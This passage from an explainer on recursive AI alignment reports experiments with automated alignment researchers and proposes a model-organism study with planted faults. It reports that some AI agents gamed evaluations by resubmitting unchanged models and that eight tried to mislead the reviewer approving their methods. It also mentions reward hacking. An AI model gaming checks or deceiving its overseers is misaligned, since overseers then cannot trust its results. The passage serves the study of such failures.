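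For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on an additional test that the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and appeared in almost all the open-ended audits by another AI.

Closing a share c of the gap multiplies the measured error by 1 − c. In two comparisons on flattery, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap, so r was roughly between 0.7 and 0.8. But these figures describe one repair with nothing pushing the error back up. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where reward hacking can cause drift.

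The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. The comparison isn't direct, because each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, though a second attempt might have fixed some of those ideas.

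In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Of these results, this is the closest to one generation of the recursion. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the best solution was chosen using the same audit that produced its score.

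A monitor found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their methods. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, since the model that confirmed the cheating was Opus 4.8, the same model as the researchers, and may share their blind spots.

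Chen and colleagues point out that agents can't optimise against failures that nobody has a test for. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability once failures appear only in tasks that last days. Either problem would reduce d, the share of the error that developers detect.

### Following a system through its successors

These studies each measure a single round of training or repair. None follows a system through many generations in which each version helps build the next, so they can't show whether the overall r is above or below 1.

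Researchers could measure it on a small scale with *model organisms*, models they deliberately make misaligned to study them. Transformer notes that the name alludes to fruit flies, which biologists use because they are easy to study.

The experiment could start with 20 copies of a small model that misbehaves in 5% of test cases. Each copy would write the training data and choose the repairs for a successor built from a fresh, slightly larger base model. Each successor would then do the same for the next model, continuing for ten generations. In a comparison group, one fixed outside model would do this work for every generation. Comparing the two groups would show whether help from the system being repaired makes a difference.

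A separate team would audit every generation, using the same judges and tests that no model in the experiment had seen. The team would need about 7,000 tests per generation to distinguish reliably between error rates of 5% and 4%. By the tenth generation a few hundred would be enough, because the error rate would be about 0.5% if r were 0.8 and 31% if r were 1.2. Repeating the experiment with starting error rates of 1%, 10% and 20% would show whether the basin has an edge, meaning a starting error rate above which errors grow rather than shrink over the generations.

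The researchers should also plant a fault that appears only in conditions missing from the developers' own tests, such as when the model has permission to modify itself. If Christiano is right, a sufficiently corrigible model would help to find and remove the fault, whereas if Gillen is right, the visible error would fall but the fault would remain. Experiments on small models couldn't establish what a superintelligence would do, but if the fault remained even in those models, developers would have little reason to rely on a basin in more capable systems.
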